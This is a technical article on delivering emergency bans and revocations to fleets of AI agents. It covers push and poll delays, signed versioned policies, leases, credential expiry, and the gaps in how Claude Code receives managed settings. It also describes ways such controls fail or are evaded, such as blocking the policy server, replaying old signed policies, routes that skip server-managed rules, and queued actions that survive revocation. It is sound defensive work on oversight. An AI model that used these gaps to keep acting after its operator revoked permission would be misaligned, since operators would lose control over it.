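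The operator can also send the rule in advance. Apple lets organisations load settings onto devices and activate them later by sending one small value. The travel company could likewise store a "no booking lookups" rule on every machine, then send only the instruction to turn it on. This kill switch needs very little data, but it covers only faults the company has anticipated.

### Delivery times in device management

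Rapid7's tCell, which protects web applications against attack, has one of the shortest documented delays. According to the company's *Policy Change Propagation*, the service takes a few seconds to generate a policy and usually less than a second to deliver it. The product uses a 60-second long poll, and the server answers as soon as the policy is ready rather than waiting the full 60 seconds.

Other products are slower. Clients from the security company Trellix poll for their configuration every 15 minutes by default, and an administrator can choose any interval from one minute to one day. Google Cloud virtual machines can take 10 to 15 minutes to enforce a changed policy for Google Cloud's monitoring software, according to *gcloud preview compute instances ops-agents policies update*.

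Group Policy, the system built into Windows for managing office PCs, checks for changes every 90 minutes plus a random delay of up to 30, according to Microsoft's *Group Policy Processing*. If Windows draws a new random delay each time, the mean wait for the next check is about 53 minutes and the longest is two hours. Microsoft says the random delay keeps PCs from all checking at once. Before a PC can fetch a change, the servers that hold the policies must copy it among themselves, and part of that copying runs only every 15 minutes. Some settings take effect only when the user logs on or the computer restarts. An administrator can force an early refresh, but Microsoft advises against shortening the regular interval because of the extra load.

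Microsoft says Intune notifications can take from "immediately up to a few hours", and devices routinely check in about every eight hours. In *Speed where it matters*, Cabello Serrano (2026), an Intune product manager, says 90% of policy updates, app deployments and device actions take under an hour. That figure combines policy changes with commands to single devices, so it does not show how fast policy changes alone arrive. If the travel company's ban spread at that rate, 400 agents could still lack it after an hour.

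Patch My PC tested a single restriction that locked the Windows Settings app and found it active within five to ten minutes. It also found that Intune waited roughly 30 minutes before notifying the same device again. That wait could delay the correction if the travel company banned the wrong tool and sent a fix ten minutes later. According to Cabello Serrano's more recent account, each change requiring action now triggers its own notification, even when several follow in quick succession.

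Apple devices keep a persistent connection to Apple's push service, but a Vision Pro headset receives notifications only while it is unlocked and someone is wearing it.

| Product | Usual route | Time for a change to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 tCell | Long poll with a 60-second limit | Seconds |
| Trellix | Polling every 15 minutes | Mean 7.5 minutes, longest 15 (calculated) |
| Google Cloud monitoring software | Asynchronous update | 10 to 15 minutes |
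| Windows Group Policy | Polling every 90 to 120 minutes | Mean 53 minutes, longest 120, plus copying between servers (calculated) |
| Microsoft Intune | Push, with a check-in about every 8 hours | Under an hour for 90% of updates and actions |
| Apple devices | Push over a persistent connection | No figure given |
| Firefox | Push, with a check every 24 hours | No figure given for push; up to 24 hours by timer alone |

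These figures are defaults and vendors' figures for connected devices, and none comes from a fleet of AI agents. Claude Code polls hourly, an interval between Trellix's and Group Policy's. The products differ partly because they manage different machines. Web applications usually run on servers that stay connected, while Intune also manages phones and laptops that sleep, lose their network or run out of battery. The travel company has both kinds of machine, so it should measure its servers and laptops separately.

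Choosing which machines should receive a rule can add delay. Intune can build a group automatically from properties such as a device's name, but a new device may take minutes or hours to appear in the group, so it misses the group's policies at its first check-in. New agent sessions may start every minute, so an emergency ban should apply to the whole fleet by default, not to a group that the system has to calculate.

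Withdrawing a restriction can be slower than imposing it. Microsoft warns that some devices accept a less restrictive profile only after an administrator removes them from Intune and enrols them again. Operators should test withdrawing a restriction as well as imposing one.

### Signatures and rising version numbers

An agent also has to be able to tell whether a rule is genuine, because an attacker who controls its network connection could otherwise send a policy that lifts the ban. The operator therefore signs each policy with a private key, and the agent checks the signature with a matching public key supplied with its software. The check fails if anyone changes even one character of the policy.

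A valid signature does not prove that a policy is current. Suppose policy 41 allows the booking lookup and policy 42 bans it. An attacker who kept a copy of policy 41 could send it again, and its signature would still be valid. The Update Framework's *Security* describes this as a rollback attack. An agent defends against it by remembering the highest version number it has accepted and refusing anything lower.

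The Update Framework is an open specification for protecting software updates, and it can deliver any kind of file, including a policy. Before downloading the file, the client fetches short signed descriptions of what is available. It checks that each has enough valid signatures, that its version number has not gone down, and that it has not expired. If an attacker blocks policy 42 and keeps returning policy 41 to an agent that already has it, the version number has not gone down, so the client can detect the problem only from the expiry date. The attacker can still prevent the update from arriving.

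Because agents reject any policy with a lower number than their current one, an operator cannot undo a mistake by resending the previous policy. If policy 42 bans the wrong tool, the operator has to publish the text of policy 41 as policy 43. An attacker who obtained a signing key could also exploit the numbering by issuing policy 999,999,999, after which agents would refuse every genuine policy. Under the framework, the operator can recover by replacing the affected keys, which makes clients discard their stored version records.

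Strong protection of keys can slow an emergency response. The framework requires the keys that vouch for files to stay out of automated systems, and recommends keeping them offline. At night, someone may have to fetch a device from a safe before the company can sign a ban. However, the framework allows the main key to delegate trust for certain files to another key. The travel company could give its on-call engineer a hardware key that signs only a list of bans, and write the agents' software so that this list can only remove permissions. A thief with that key could then stop the agents from working, but could not give them new powers.

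These checks work only if the software performs them correctly. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in a version of the framework written in Go. That version checked for rollback incorrectly, so an attacker could force clients to install older software. An operator can test for this flaw by offering an agent an old, correctly signed policy and confirming that the agent refuses it.

Someone may also alter a policy after it arrives. Firefox verifies signatures when it synchronises, but by default it does not recheck the stored copy on every read, because this slows the browser. An agent on a laptop that the user controls may need to recheck its stored policy on every read.

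### Rules that never arrive

A delivery system can fail without an obvious error. Cisco's Secure Workload, which controls the network connections a company's servers may make, limits how many policies each client can hold. If the complete set does not fit, the system does not push the latest version, according to Cisco's *If There Are Too Many Policies for the Agent*. One emergency rule could therefore take a client over the limit, and the client would miss that rule and every other change in the same version.

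To fix this, the administrator must merge rules or shorten lists of addresses, enforce the policy again and check for anything the system skipped. This is slow during an incident. An operator can find the limit beforehand by sending a test policy somewhat longer than the current one.

A failed update may also look like an empty policy. By default, if Firefox has no stored settings and cannot reach the server, it returns an empty list to the component that requested them, without raising an error there. Mozilla also warns that a failed synchronisation can leave the stored list empty. An agent that read its banned tools from such a list would find no bans. The software should therefore distinguish an empty list from one that did not arrive.

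Push channels have their own hidden faults. Apple's push service requires a certificate that the administrator has to renew every year. Omnissa, which makes device-management software, warns that renewal revokes the old certificate, so the server cannot manage Apple devices until someone uploads the new one. Company firewalls can also block notifications. Intune devices then wait for their scheduled check-ins, and a change that normally takes minutes may take eight hours.

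The fallback may not work. A Firefox user who had turned push off reported that the browser never downloaded the files it uses to recognise revoked website certificates, even on installations that were months old, although a Mozilla developer had expected a daily timer to fetch them. This is one user's report, but an operator can easily check for the same problem by turning off push on a few machines and seeing whether a new rule still arrives.

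A device that has recently refreshed its settings may still lack a new rule. Windows has a feature called Config Refresh that can reapply Intune settings every 30 minutes, but Patch My PC points out that it uses only settings already stored on the device and never contacts Intune. Intune's reports can also lag behind the device's actual state. Several administrators who commented on Cabello Serrano's article complained that they could not see whether a synchronisation had worked or why it was pending.

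The operator should therefore compare confirmations with the full list of agents. If 3,800 of the travel company's agents confirm the ban and the other 200 send nothing, a display that counts error messages shows no problems. Dividing confirmations by the number of agents that should have the rule gives 95% coverage, and the list identifies the 200 that someone still has to find.

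## Limiting how long an agent may act on old rules

The 200 agents that sent no confirmation may be switched off, or they may have lost contact with the policy server and still be calling the booking lookup. The server receives nothing in either case. An operator can limit the harm by deciding in advance how long an agent may work without confirming its policy and what the agent does when that time runs out.

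### When an agent cannot confirm its policy

An agent that cannot get a valid, current policy can fail open, which means carrying on without one. It can fail closed and stop. Or it can fail stale and keep using the last good policy it received. The cost depends on why the policy is missing:

| Behaviour | Server down, no new rule | Server down, new ban issued | Someone blocks the connection on purpose |
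|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Work continues without any bans | The new ban has no effect, and neither do the old ones | The blocker gets rid of every ban |
| Fail closed | Work stops | Work stops, including the forbidden action | The blocker can halt the agents |
| Fail stale | Work continues under the existing bans | The forbidden action continues | The blocker keeps the old policy for as long as the block lasts |

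Suppose the travel company's policy server breaks down for an hour. If its agents fail closed, the company loses up to 4,000 agent-hours of work. If they fail open, work continues, but the agents ignore every existing ban, including those unrelated to bookings. If they fail stale, the breakdown usually does no harm, because the policy rarely changes within an hour. Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic, has adopted fail stale for its own configuration.

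Failing stale does harm if an employee reports the passport leak during that same hour. If breakdowns and emergencies were independent, a server that is down 0.1% of the time would miss only one emergency in a thousand. The true risk is higher because an attack or a faulty software release can cause both at once.

People also block connections deliberately. A call-centre worker who finds a ban inconvenient can add a firewall rule that stops a laptop from contacting the policy server. Blocking the connection removes every ban from an agent that fails open, and keeps the old policy in force on one that fails stale. An agent that fails closed would stop, so the worker would gain nothing. However, failing closed gives outsiders a reason to attack the policy server, since flooding it with traffic would halt all 4,000 agents.

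An agent that has never received a policy cannot fail stale. If the company runs each task in a new container, a sealed-off environment that starts with an empty disk, every agent begins without a stored policy and has to fail open or closed if it cannot fetch one. Claude Code has an option to fail closed at startup. The company could also build a recent policy into the container, but it would then have to rebuild the container regularly to keep the policy current.

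### Leases

A lease lets an agent fail stale for a limited time, after which it fails closed. Gray and Cheriton proposed the method in *Leases* (1989) for workstations that kept copies of files from a shared server. A workstation with a ten-second lease on a program could run its own copy for ten seconds without checking whether the file had changed. Before installing a new version, the server had to wait until each leaseholder had agreed or its lease had expired. An unreachable workstation could therefore delay the new version by at most ten seconds, and no workstation ran an outdated copy.

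An operator with a leaking tool should not wait for the agents to agree. It should publish the ban at once and accept that some agents will use the old policy until their leases lapse. Let L be the length of the lease and P the interval at which agents renew it. An agent goes on longest under the old policy if it renews just before the ban and then loses its connection:

**longest staleness = L + clock error**

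An outage does the most damage to an agent that was just about to renew, because it has already used up P of its lease:

**longest outage an agent is sure to survive = L − P**

This second formula assumes that after a failed renewal the agent retries at short intervals instead of waiting another P.

Gray and Cheriton point out that a leaseholder with a slow clock may go on using a lease that has expired on the server, whereas a fast clock only causes extra renewals. In their design, the holder shortens its lease to allow for clock differences and for the time the server's message took to arrive. Laptops can introduce a much larger error because some of the timers available to programmers stop while a computer sleeps. A 15-minute lease could still have ten minutes left after a night with the lid closed. The agent's software therefore needs a clock that keeps running during sleep and that the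 user cannot set back.

Leases also let the operator work out when silent agents are no longer acting on the old rules. If the travel company uses 15-minute leases, each of the 200 silent agents will have either loaded the ban or stopped by 15 minutes after its publication, plus the allowance for clocks. This holds even if the policy server crashes and loses its records. As Gray and Cheriton note, a server can recover safely if it stores only the length of the longest lease it has granted and waits that long after a crash.

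### Fifteen minutes or twenty-four hours

The table compares two lease lengths for the travel company's 4,000 agents, which renew every five minutes in both cases. It ignores clock error.

| | 15-minute lease | 24-hour lease |
|---|---|---|
| Longest use of the old policy after losing contact | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
| Outage that every agent is sure to survive | 10 minutes | 23 hours 55 minutes |
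| Work lost in a 30-minute outage | About 1,170 agent-hours | None |
| Work lost in a nine-hour outage | About 35,000 agent-hours | None |

An agent's lease has on average 12.5 minutes left when an outage starts, so a half-hour outage stops each agent for about 17.5 minutes. The length of each outage matters as much as the total downtime. If nine hours of downtime in a year come as 54 ten-minute outages, the 15-minute lease never stops an agent, but a single nine-hour outage stops them all for most of a working day.

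Connected agents would receive the ban within five minutes under either lease, so the lease length matters only for agents that lose contact. Suppose 40 agents lose their connection to the policy server, but not to the booking system, just before the ban. At ten lookups an hour each, they could make up to 100 forbidden lookups under the 15-minute lease and up to 9,600 under the 24-hour lease.

The sleeping laptop was closed for less than a day, so under a 24-hour lease its agent could resume work under the old policy until its next renewal. A 15-minute lease would have expired overnight, so the agent would have to fetch the new policy before resuming work.

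Short leases also expose connection faults early. An agent behind a firewall that permanently blocks the policy server stops working on its first day, and its user complains. Without a lease, the company might discover the fault only during an emergency.

The company can make a short lease less risky by separating renewals from the policy server. A renewal can be a small signed file that records policy 42 as current at 10:05. Every agent uses the same file, so several independent web hosts can supply copies, and the signature prevents them from forging one. The expiry dates in The Update Framework work in much the same way. A machine must still sign a new file every few minutes, so its key has to stay online. A thief with that key could keep renewing an old policy but could not issue a new one.

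Gray and Cheriton suggested a similar method for files that many workstations shared. The server would periodically broadcast one renewal for all the files, leaving out any that someone wanted to change. The travel company could broadcast a list of permitted tools every five minutes and impose its ban by dropping the booking lookup from the list. Agents that received the new list would stop calling the tool at once. The other agents would lose permission to use it within 15 minutes.

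### Shorter limits for riskier actions

An operator can set a different lease for each type of action, so that a breakdown stops the dangerous ones first. The travel company might choose these limits:

| Action | Lease | During a policy server outage |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public timetables | 24 hours | Continues for up to a day |
| Reading customers' bookings | 15 minutes | Stops after 10 to 15 minutes |
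| Sending e-mail to customers | 5 minutes, renewed every minute | Stops after 4 to 5 minutes |
| Paying refunds | None: the agent checks before each payment | Stops at once |

Reading a file should generally have a longer lease than sending money, because a read leaves the data unchanged. But a read can still do harm if the agent passes on what it has read, as in the leaking lookup. The lease for a read should therefore depend on how sensitive the data is and where the agent can send it.

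Checking before every action, which prevented nearly all the forbidden actions in *Deny Without Disabling*, is equivalent to a lease of zero length. It produces more traffic than a longer lease, and Gray and Cheriton's model can estimate how much. If an agent acts R times per unit of time and renews its lease only when it needs to, a lease of length L divides the number of checks by 1 + R × L. In the file system they studied, a workstation read files 0.864 times a second, so a ten-second lease should have cut the checks to about a tenth. Their simulation from recorded file use agreed closely. Longer leases eliminated few additional checks.

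If each of the travel company's agents called a tool every ten seconds, checking every call would generate 400 requests a second. A 15-minute lease would reduce that to about four. A web server can handle 400 small requests a second, so a company of this size could check each payment without overloading the server. The bigger drawback is that payments would stop whenever the policy server was unreachable.

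A lease that expires in the middle of a job can also do damage. Before an agent cancels a customer's flight to book another, it should confirm that its lease will last long enough for both steps.

For a fast agent, a limit in minutes may allow a great deal of harm. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) multiplies an agent's speed by the lifetime of its credential to get the number of unauthorised actions it can take after revocation. At 100 calls a second, a one-minute credential allows 6,000 calls. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity-management company Okta, proposes credentials that expire after a set number of uses. In a simulation with 100 calls per time step, a credential lasting 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised calls, while one limited to 50 uses allowed 50. Notifying the agent immediately allowed 500, because the notice took five steps to arrive. These results follow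 from the simulation's settings, so they illustrate the arithmetic and do not test a real system.

A limit on uses works badly for slow agents. An agent that makes ten lookups an hour would take five hours to use up 50, whereas a 15-minute lease would allow it only two or three. The use limit is stricter only above 200 lookups an hour. Since a malfunctioning agent may suddenly speed up, the company should apply both limits and let the credential expire at whichever the agent reaches first. However, each agent has its own allowance, so 4,000 agents with 50 uses each could still make 200,000 lookups in total.

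### Credentials as leases

These limits depend on the agent's own software, which a determined user may alter. If the agent needs a credential that expires, the service it calls can enforce the limit instead. One such credential is an access token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains how tokens work in Entra, Microsoft's login system for organisations. The service checks the token's signature and reads the permissions and expiry time written inside. It does not check with Entra again, so an ordinary token remains valid until it expires.

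The token's lifetime is therefore the length of a lease. Entra's tokens last one hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes but found that they made its services less reliable and worse to use without eliminating the risk.

Microsoft then added a push mechanism called Continuous Access Evaluation. Entra notifies services such as Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams when an administrator disables an account, resets its password or revokes its sessions. The service can then reject the account's tokens before they expire. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time, but warns that notifications can take up to 15 minutes. Because revocation no longer depends on expiry, tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours.

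Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer token lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". If a notification never arrived, a stolen token could work for up to 28 hours instead of one. Whether longer lifetimes are worthwhile depends on how often notifications are lost. If revocation comes at a random point in a token's life, a one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average and a 28-hour token has 14 hours. Even if every delivered notification took the full 15 minutes, 28-hour tokens with notifications would have the shorter average delay as long as fewer than about 2% of notifications were lost, though the longest delay would still be 28 times as long.

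Continuous Access Evaluation is poorly suited to banning a single tool, because most of its events concern a whole account. An administrator can instead change an access policy or remove an account from a group, but Microsoft says this may not take effect for up to a day. Microsoft has reduced the delay to two hours for some policy updates. For an urgent change, it advises revoking the user's sessions. Restoring an account typically takes 15 minutes for SharePoint Online and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange Online.

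An agent may also run under a software account instead of a person's. Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system can now cut off some of these accounts from Microsoft Graph, its main interface for business data, within minutes. The software must declare support for the feature, which also has scope and licensing limits.

Companies need a common format to exchange such notifications. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops identity standards, approved three specifications for exchanging security events. Companies including Apple, IBM and Okta have adopted them. One of the three, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines a message that a session has ended and another that the permissions in a token have changed. The second message would suit the travel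 company better, because it could withdraw access to bookings without ending the session. The specification covers "human or robotic users", but it lets the receiving service decide how to respond to a message.

According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the group responsible for these standards decided in September 2026 to revise a companion document meant to help different companies' products work together. Olivier (2026), who co-chairs another of the foundation's groups, writes that work is under way to extend the standards to AI agents. An operator cannot yet assume that every service its agents use will accept a revocation message, so it should keep token lifetimes short for those that do not.

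### How long a deleted credential keeps working

A deleted credential may keep working briefly because a large cloud provider checks credentials on many servers, and the deletion takes time to reach them all. In *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, Agavriloae measured a delay of about four seconds at Amazon Web Services (AWS). During that time, an attacker could use a deleted access key to create a new one. AWS has since prevented this, but according to Agavriloae, the delay still affects other changes to permissions.

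Four seconds is short compared with how long some Google keys keep working after deletion. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon deleted a key in each of ten trials, then sent three to five requests a second until requests stopped succeeding. The keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a range from nearly eight to nearly 23. Access faded unevenly, and one minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google had told the user in its console that a deleted key would no longer work, but it closed Leon's report without planning a fix.

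An operator that tests a deleted key once and sees a refusal may therefore have reached a server that had already updated. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes and watching the key's use throughout. Two other types of Google credential stopped working much sooner, so an operator can shorten the delay by choosing one of them before an emergency.

| Credential or change | Time until access ends |
|---|---|
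| Deleted AWS credential | About 4 seconds (Agavriloae) |
| Deleted Google service account key | About 5 seconds (Leon) |
| Deleted Gemini key of the newer type | About 1 minute (Leon) |
| Changed Google Cloud access policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or more (Google Cloud) |
| Disabled Microsoft account, with notification | Near real time, up to 15 minutes (Microsoft) |
| Deleted Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes (Leon) |
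| Microsoft token without notification | Up to 1 hour by default (Microsoft) |
| Changed Microsoft policy or group | Up to 1 day, or 2 hours in some cases (Microsoft) |

Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* warns that group membership changes can also be slow there, usually taking several minutes but sometimes hours. Removing a member generally takes longer than adding one, so restrictions arrive later than new permissions. An operator who needs a change to take effect quickly is better off changing the access policy directly.

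Temporary AWS credentials can last 12 hours, but an administrator can cancel them early. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the system then rejects every credential issued before a cut-off time, which it sets about 30 seconds in the future to catch any agent that renews its credential while the change is still spreading. An agent that can log in again after the cut-off gets a new credential and carries on, so the travel company would also have to remove the permission itself. Cancelling sessions affects everyone who shares the role, and some may lose unsaved work.

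Credentials without an expiry date can keep working long after they have been forgotten. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) reports that the firm Truffle Security rechecked 10,616 complete AWS key pairs that had leaked in public. It found that 9,308 of them (88%) still worked, and that 768 corporate credentials gave full control of a cloud account. If an agent has a key that never expires, the operator has no upper limit on how long the agent can act on old rules and depends on somebody noticing the problem.

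For a temporary ban, suspension is often better than deletion. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording each agent's identity as registered, active, suspended or retired. Suspending an agent stops its work but preserves the records that investigators need, and the operator can reactivate it later.

### What happened with web certificates

Web browsers have dealt with this problem for decades. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed file that links its name to a cryptographic key. If someone steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate. Browsers used to check for revoked certificates by downloading a list of them or by asking the issuer about a particular one.

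Those checks sometimes failed for innocent reasons, such as an issuer's server being down or a hotel's Wi-Fi blocking all traffic until the guest logged in. If browsers had refused to open a site whenever its check failed, every website would have depended on its issuer's server, so most browsers ignored the failure. But an attacker able to impersonate a website could usually block the revocation check too. In 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Google's Chrome browser stopped making the checks by default and began receiving a short list of important revocations through its update system.

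The browsers had failed open, meaning they accepted a certificate when they could not check whether it was still valid. A website could ask for stricter treatment by obtaining a certificate that required recent proof of validity, which the site would fetch and pass to the browser. The proof expired after a few days, so it worked as a lease. Few sites used the option, and Chrome never enforced it.

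The industry has since moved towards shorter certificate lifetimes. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on common rules, cut the maximum from 398 days to 200 on March 15, 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, stopped answering browsers' queries about whether individual certificates had been revoked in August 2025 and now publishes only lists of revoked ones. In January 2026 it began offering everyone certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week. The forum's rules do not require issuers to revoke certificates with such short lifetimes, because they soon expire.

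Websites with shorter-lived certificates can survive only shorter outages at the issuer. A website that renews a 90-day certificate every 60 days can survive a 30-day outage, while one that renews a 160-hour certificate every three days can survive 88 hours. Nobody could run a large website on such short certificates if each had to be installed by hand. Let's Encrypt automated the work and made it free, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes its near-universal use to this.

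Even a six-day certificate lifetime would be far too long for the travel company's ban. Certificate issuers have to accept long leases because they deal with millions of websites run by strangers. The travel company runs both the policy server and the agents, so it can renew leases every few minutes. It should still avoid the browsers' mistake of ignoring a failed check, because an attacker can cause the failure.

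Browsers still use push too. Firefox now downloads a compressed record of revoked certificates in advance, so it can check a site's certificate without contacting the issuer. Certificate expiry limits the harm to people whose browsers miss the update. An operator of agents can combine push and leases in the same way.

### What revocation cannot do

Revocation only affects what an agent does next. If the agent has already sent a passport number to another traveller, revocation cannot undo the disclosure. Other completed actions may be reversible, but only by a further action. For example, the company can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but the customer may refuse.

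*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the effect of revoking permission depends on how far an operation has progressed, which the operator may not know. If an agent orders a ticket and the connection times out, the airline may or may not have issued it. Revoking the agent's permission doesn't resolve that uncertainty, so somebody has to check with the airline before another agent tries again, or the customer may end up with two tickets.

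Work can also continue after the agent that started it has lost its credential. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves something with an outside provider and puts the next step in a queue. The operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit. Another machine then takes the step from the queue and completes the reservation, because it doesn't need the revoked token.

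Zhu and Wang reproduced the problem in a small test without real providers. A previously scheduled action still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority centrally. It was blocked in all four runs where the system that would carry it out also refused work under the old authority. The test shows that this refusal works, but it doesn't measure how often real systems need it.

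When a silent agent's lease lapses after 15 minutes, the travel company knows that the agent can no longer start a lookup, but not whether an export the agent had already queued is still running. To refuse that export, the booking system has to check the permission when the job runs as well as when the agent submits it.

Some agents are beyond the operator's reach. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its maker cannot recall the copies. A person can run the model on a private computer, write its instructions and supply its credentials. The agent does not need to contact a policy server, so it has no lease to expire. A new safety rule from the model's maker reaches the agent only if that person chooses to install it.

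Such agents are also missing from a vendor's coverage figure. A company that reports 100% coverage has updated every agent in its own fleet, but that fleet may be a small share of all the agents capable of the same harm. There is no central register for counting the rest.

Organisations whose agents work together without a common provider face a milder version of the problem. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, when a credential is revoked, nobody can reliably notify everyone who might accept it. Decentralised systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly, but these work poorly for agents that run for weeks, which have to keep obtaining new ones.

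A service owner can still restrict agents it does not control. If a call-centre worker runs a private agent with a copied booking password, the travel company can change the password, and the agent loses access whatever model it uses. If a customer's agent misuses the customer's account, the company can suspend the account. Airlines, banks and other services can do the same if they can tell which accounts and requests are causing the harm.

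## How Claude Code and other coding agents receive new rules

Coding agents mostly run on developers' computers, which employers control less tightly than their servers. The agents' makers had to decide how often an agent checks for new rules, how long it keeps using a stored copy, and whether it may start without one. Anthropic has published more about these decisions than OpenAI or GitHub, enough to trace a single ban through most kinds of Claude Code session.

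### Three routes into Claude Code

A company on Anthropic's Team or Enterprise plan can write its policy in an online console. Anthropic calls the result server-managed settings, and only the organisation's Owners can change them. The company can also use device-management software such as Intune to write the policy into the operating system, or it can place a file in a protected system folder. On any of these routes, an administrator bans a tool by adding it to a list of denied tools. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives a different timetable for each route:

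| Route | When Claude Code reads the policy | What else adds delay |
|---|---|---|
| Server-managed settings | At startup and every hour | Nothing while the machine is connected |
| Operating-system policy | At startup and every 30 minutes | The device-management software has to deliver the policy first |
| File in a system folder | At startup and whenever the file changes | Somebody has to get the file onto the machine |

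The 30-minute check is not necessarily faster than the hourly one, because Intune may first take an hour to deliver a change. Claude Code could then take another 30 minutes to detect it, for a total of 90 minutes. A file could be much faster than either, because Claude Code reloads it as soon as it changes, but only if the company's software can write to all its machines within seconds.

An emergency rule sent by the wrong route may have no effect. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of what the others contain. Server-managed settings rank first, then operating-system policy, then files. If a company has server-managed settings and its security team pushes an urgent ban to every laptop through Intune, Claude Code ignores the ban without a warning, although a developer who runs `/status` can see which sources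 it skipped. An administrator can avoid this by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to "merge", which makes Claude Code combine all the sources that administrators control.

Recent versions of Claude Code make an exception for MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. If any source under an administrator's control denies an MCP server, Claude Code blocks it. This is a useful fallback, but it blocks every tool on the server. If the booking lookup shares a server with cancellations and refunds, agents lose those too.

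Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent on whether different groups of staff can have different server-managed settings. A page from late November 2026 lists this as available on the Enterprise plan, but an older page lists it as unsupported. A company that uses groups should confirm that an emergency ban reaches all of them.

A typing error can also disable a ban. According to Anthropic, the console warns about settings that look wrong but still saves them. Claude Code then drops an invalid rule, applies the rest and shows a warning on the developer's machine, where the administrator who made the mistake may never see it. If Claude Code cannot read the list of denied tools, recent versions also withhold the permissions granted alongside it, so the error reduces the agent's access.

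### What happens when a session starts

Claude Code stores its most recently fetched server-managed policy in a local file. The next time it starts, it applies most of this copy immediately and fetches the current policy in the background, so the developer doesn't have to wait. Until the fetch finishes, the session runs under the old rules. Anthropic does not publish how long that takes, but it is probably a second or two on a good connection.

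A machine without a stored copy has no server-managed rules during that gap. If the developer signs in at startup, as on a first run or after logging out, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the policy before it opens the session. Otherwise, or if the five seconds run out, the session opens while the fetch continues. If the fetch fails, Claude Code fails open, which means it warns the developer and continues without the server-managed rules. It still applies any rules that the company has put on the device. On a machine with a stored copy, Claude Code fails stale instead and keeps using the stored policy.

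An administrator can change both behaviours with the `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting. Claude Code then waits at startup until it has fetched the current policy, and exits if it cannot. The stored copy of the policy includes the setting, so Claude Code applies it at the next start before contacting the server. For a machine that has never fetched a policy, the administrator can put the setting in the device's own policy or file.

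The drawback is that Claude Code cannot start when it cannot fetch settings from api.anthropic.com. This matters less for developers who connect directly to Anthropic, because they reach the model at the same address and could not use the agent anyway if that address were unreachable. But a fault in the settings service alone would still stop new sessions that could otherwise have run.

Anthropic can also require the settings from its side for people who sign in with a Team or Enterprise account. Claude Code then starts only if it has the settings or a recent stored copy. A copy fetched at 11:55 would presumably count as recent at 12:01, so a session started then could miss a ban published at noon.

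### What can delay a rule in a running session

If a running session's hourly request fails, the session keeps its current rules. `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` does not change this, because Claude Code reads that setting only when a session starts. Anthropic describes no limit on consecutive failures, so a running session has nothing equivalent to a lease.

The changes that take effect only after a restart include a new default model, new settings for exporting usage data, and the removal of an environment variable (a named value that programs on the machine can read). If a company changed the default because a model was faulty, sessions already running would keep using the faulty model.

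The changes that need a developer's approval include hooks, other settings that run commands on the machine, and some changes to network routing. If the developer rejects them, Claude Code exits. A ban that arrives in the same update as one of these changes may also have to wait. On a first launch, for example, Claude Code applies the update only after the developer approves it. An administrator should therefore publish an emergency ban without adding a new hook to the same policy.

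Anthropic has been reducing these approvals. Since a release on October 31, server-managed settings for Team and Enterprise logins apply without a prompt (Anthropic, 2026), but the settings documentation from late November still describes prompts for those logins. Prompts remain in at least some cases, because version 2.1.335, which Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists in early December, removed the dialog for updates that only enable a plugin. A company should check whether its own version asks for approval before it relies on a hook in an emergency.

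A Claude Code session left open for weeks still receives policy changes, but it keeps running the version it started with. An administrator can set a minimum version, which prevents older versions from starting but does not end sessions that are already running. To take an old version completely out of use, the company has to ask developers to restart Claude Code or stop it with its device-management software.

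An Owner can turn off Remote Control, a feature for steering a session from another device, across the whole organisation. But sessions already connected disconnect only when they next refresh the organisation's policy, which happens about once an hour, and only if they run version 2.1.286 or later.

### Sessions that never receive the rule

Server-managed settings reach a session only if it connects directly to Anthropic with a suitable login or key from the right organisation. Several common arrangements do not meet these conditions:

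| Session | Why it misses the server-managed rule | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses another organisation's API key | It receives the policy of the organisation that owns the key | A login token from the company's own organisation, or a file on the machine |
| Gets its key from a helper script | Such keys don't trigger the fetch | Device policy or a file |
| Uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry | Claude Code skips the fetch | A Claude apps gateway, device policy or a file |
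| Cowork on the user's own machine | Cowork never fetches these settings | By default, device policy or a file |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine or on Anthropic's servers | It also has no device policy to read | A block at the tool itself |
| Claude Tag, which works in Slack | It does not receive these settings | Claude Tag's own admin settings |

An API key is a secret that lets software use the model without a person signing in. The most likely mistake is to expect the rules a company sets for its staff to reach a build job that uses a key from the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for software developers. The job receives none of those rules, because the company's Console organisation is separate from its Team or Enterprise organisation, even if the same people run both.

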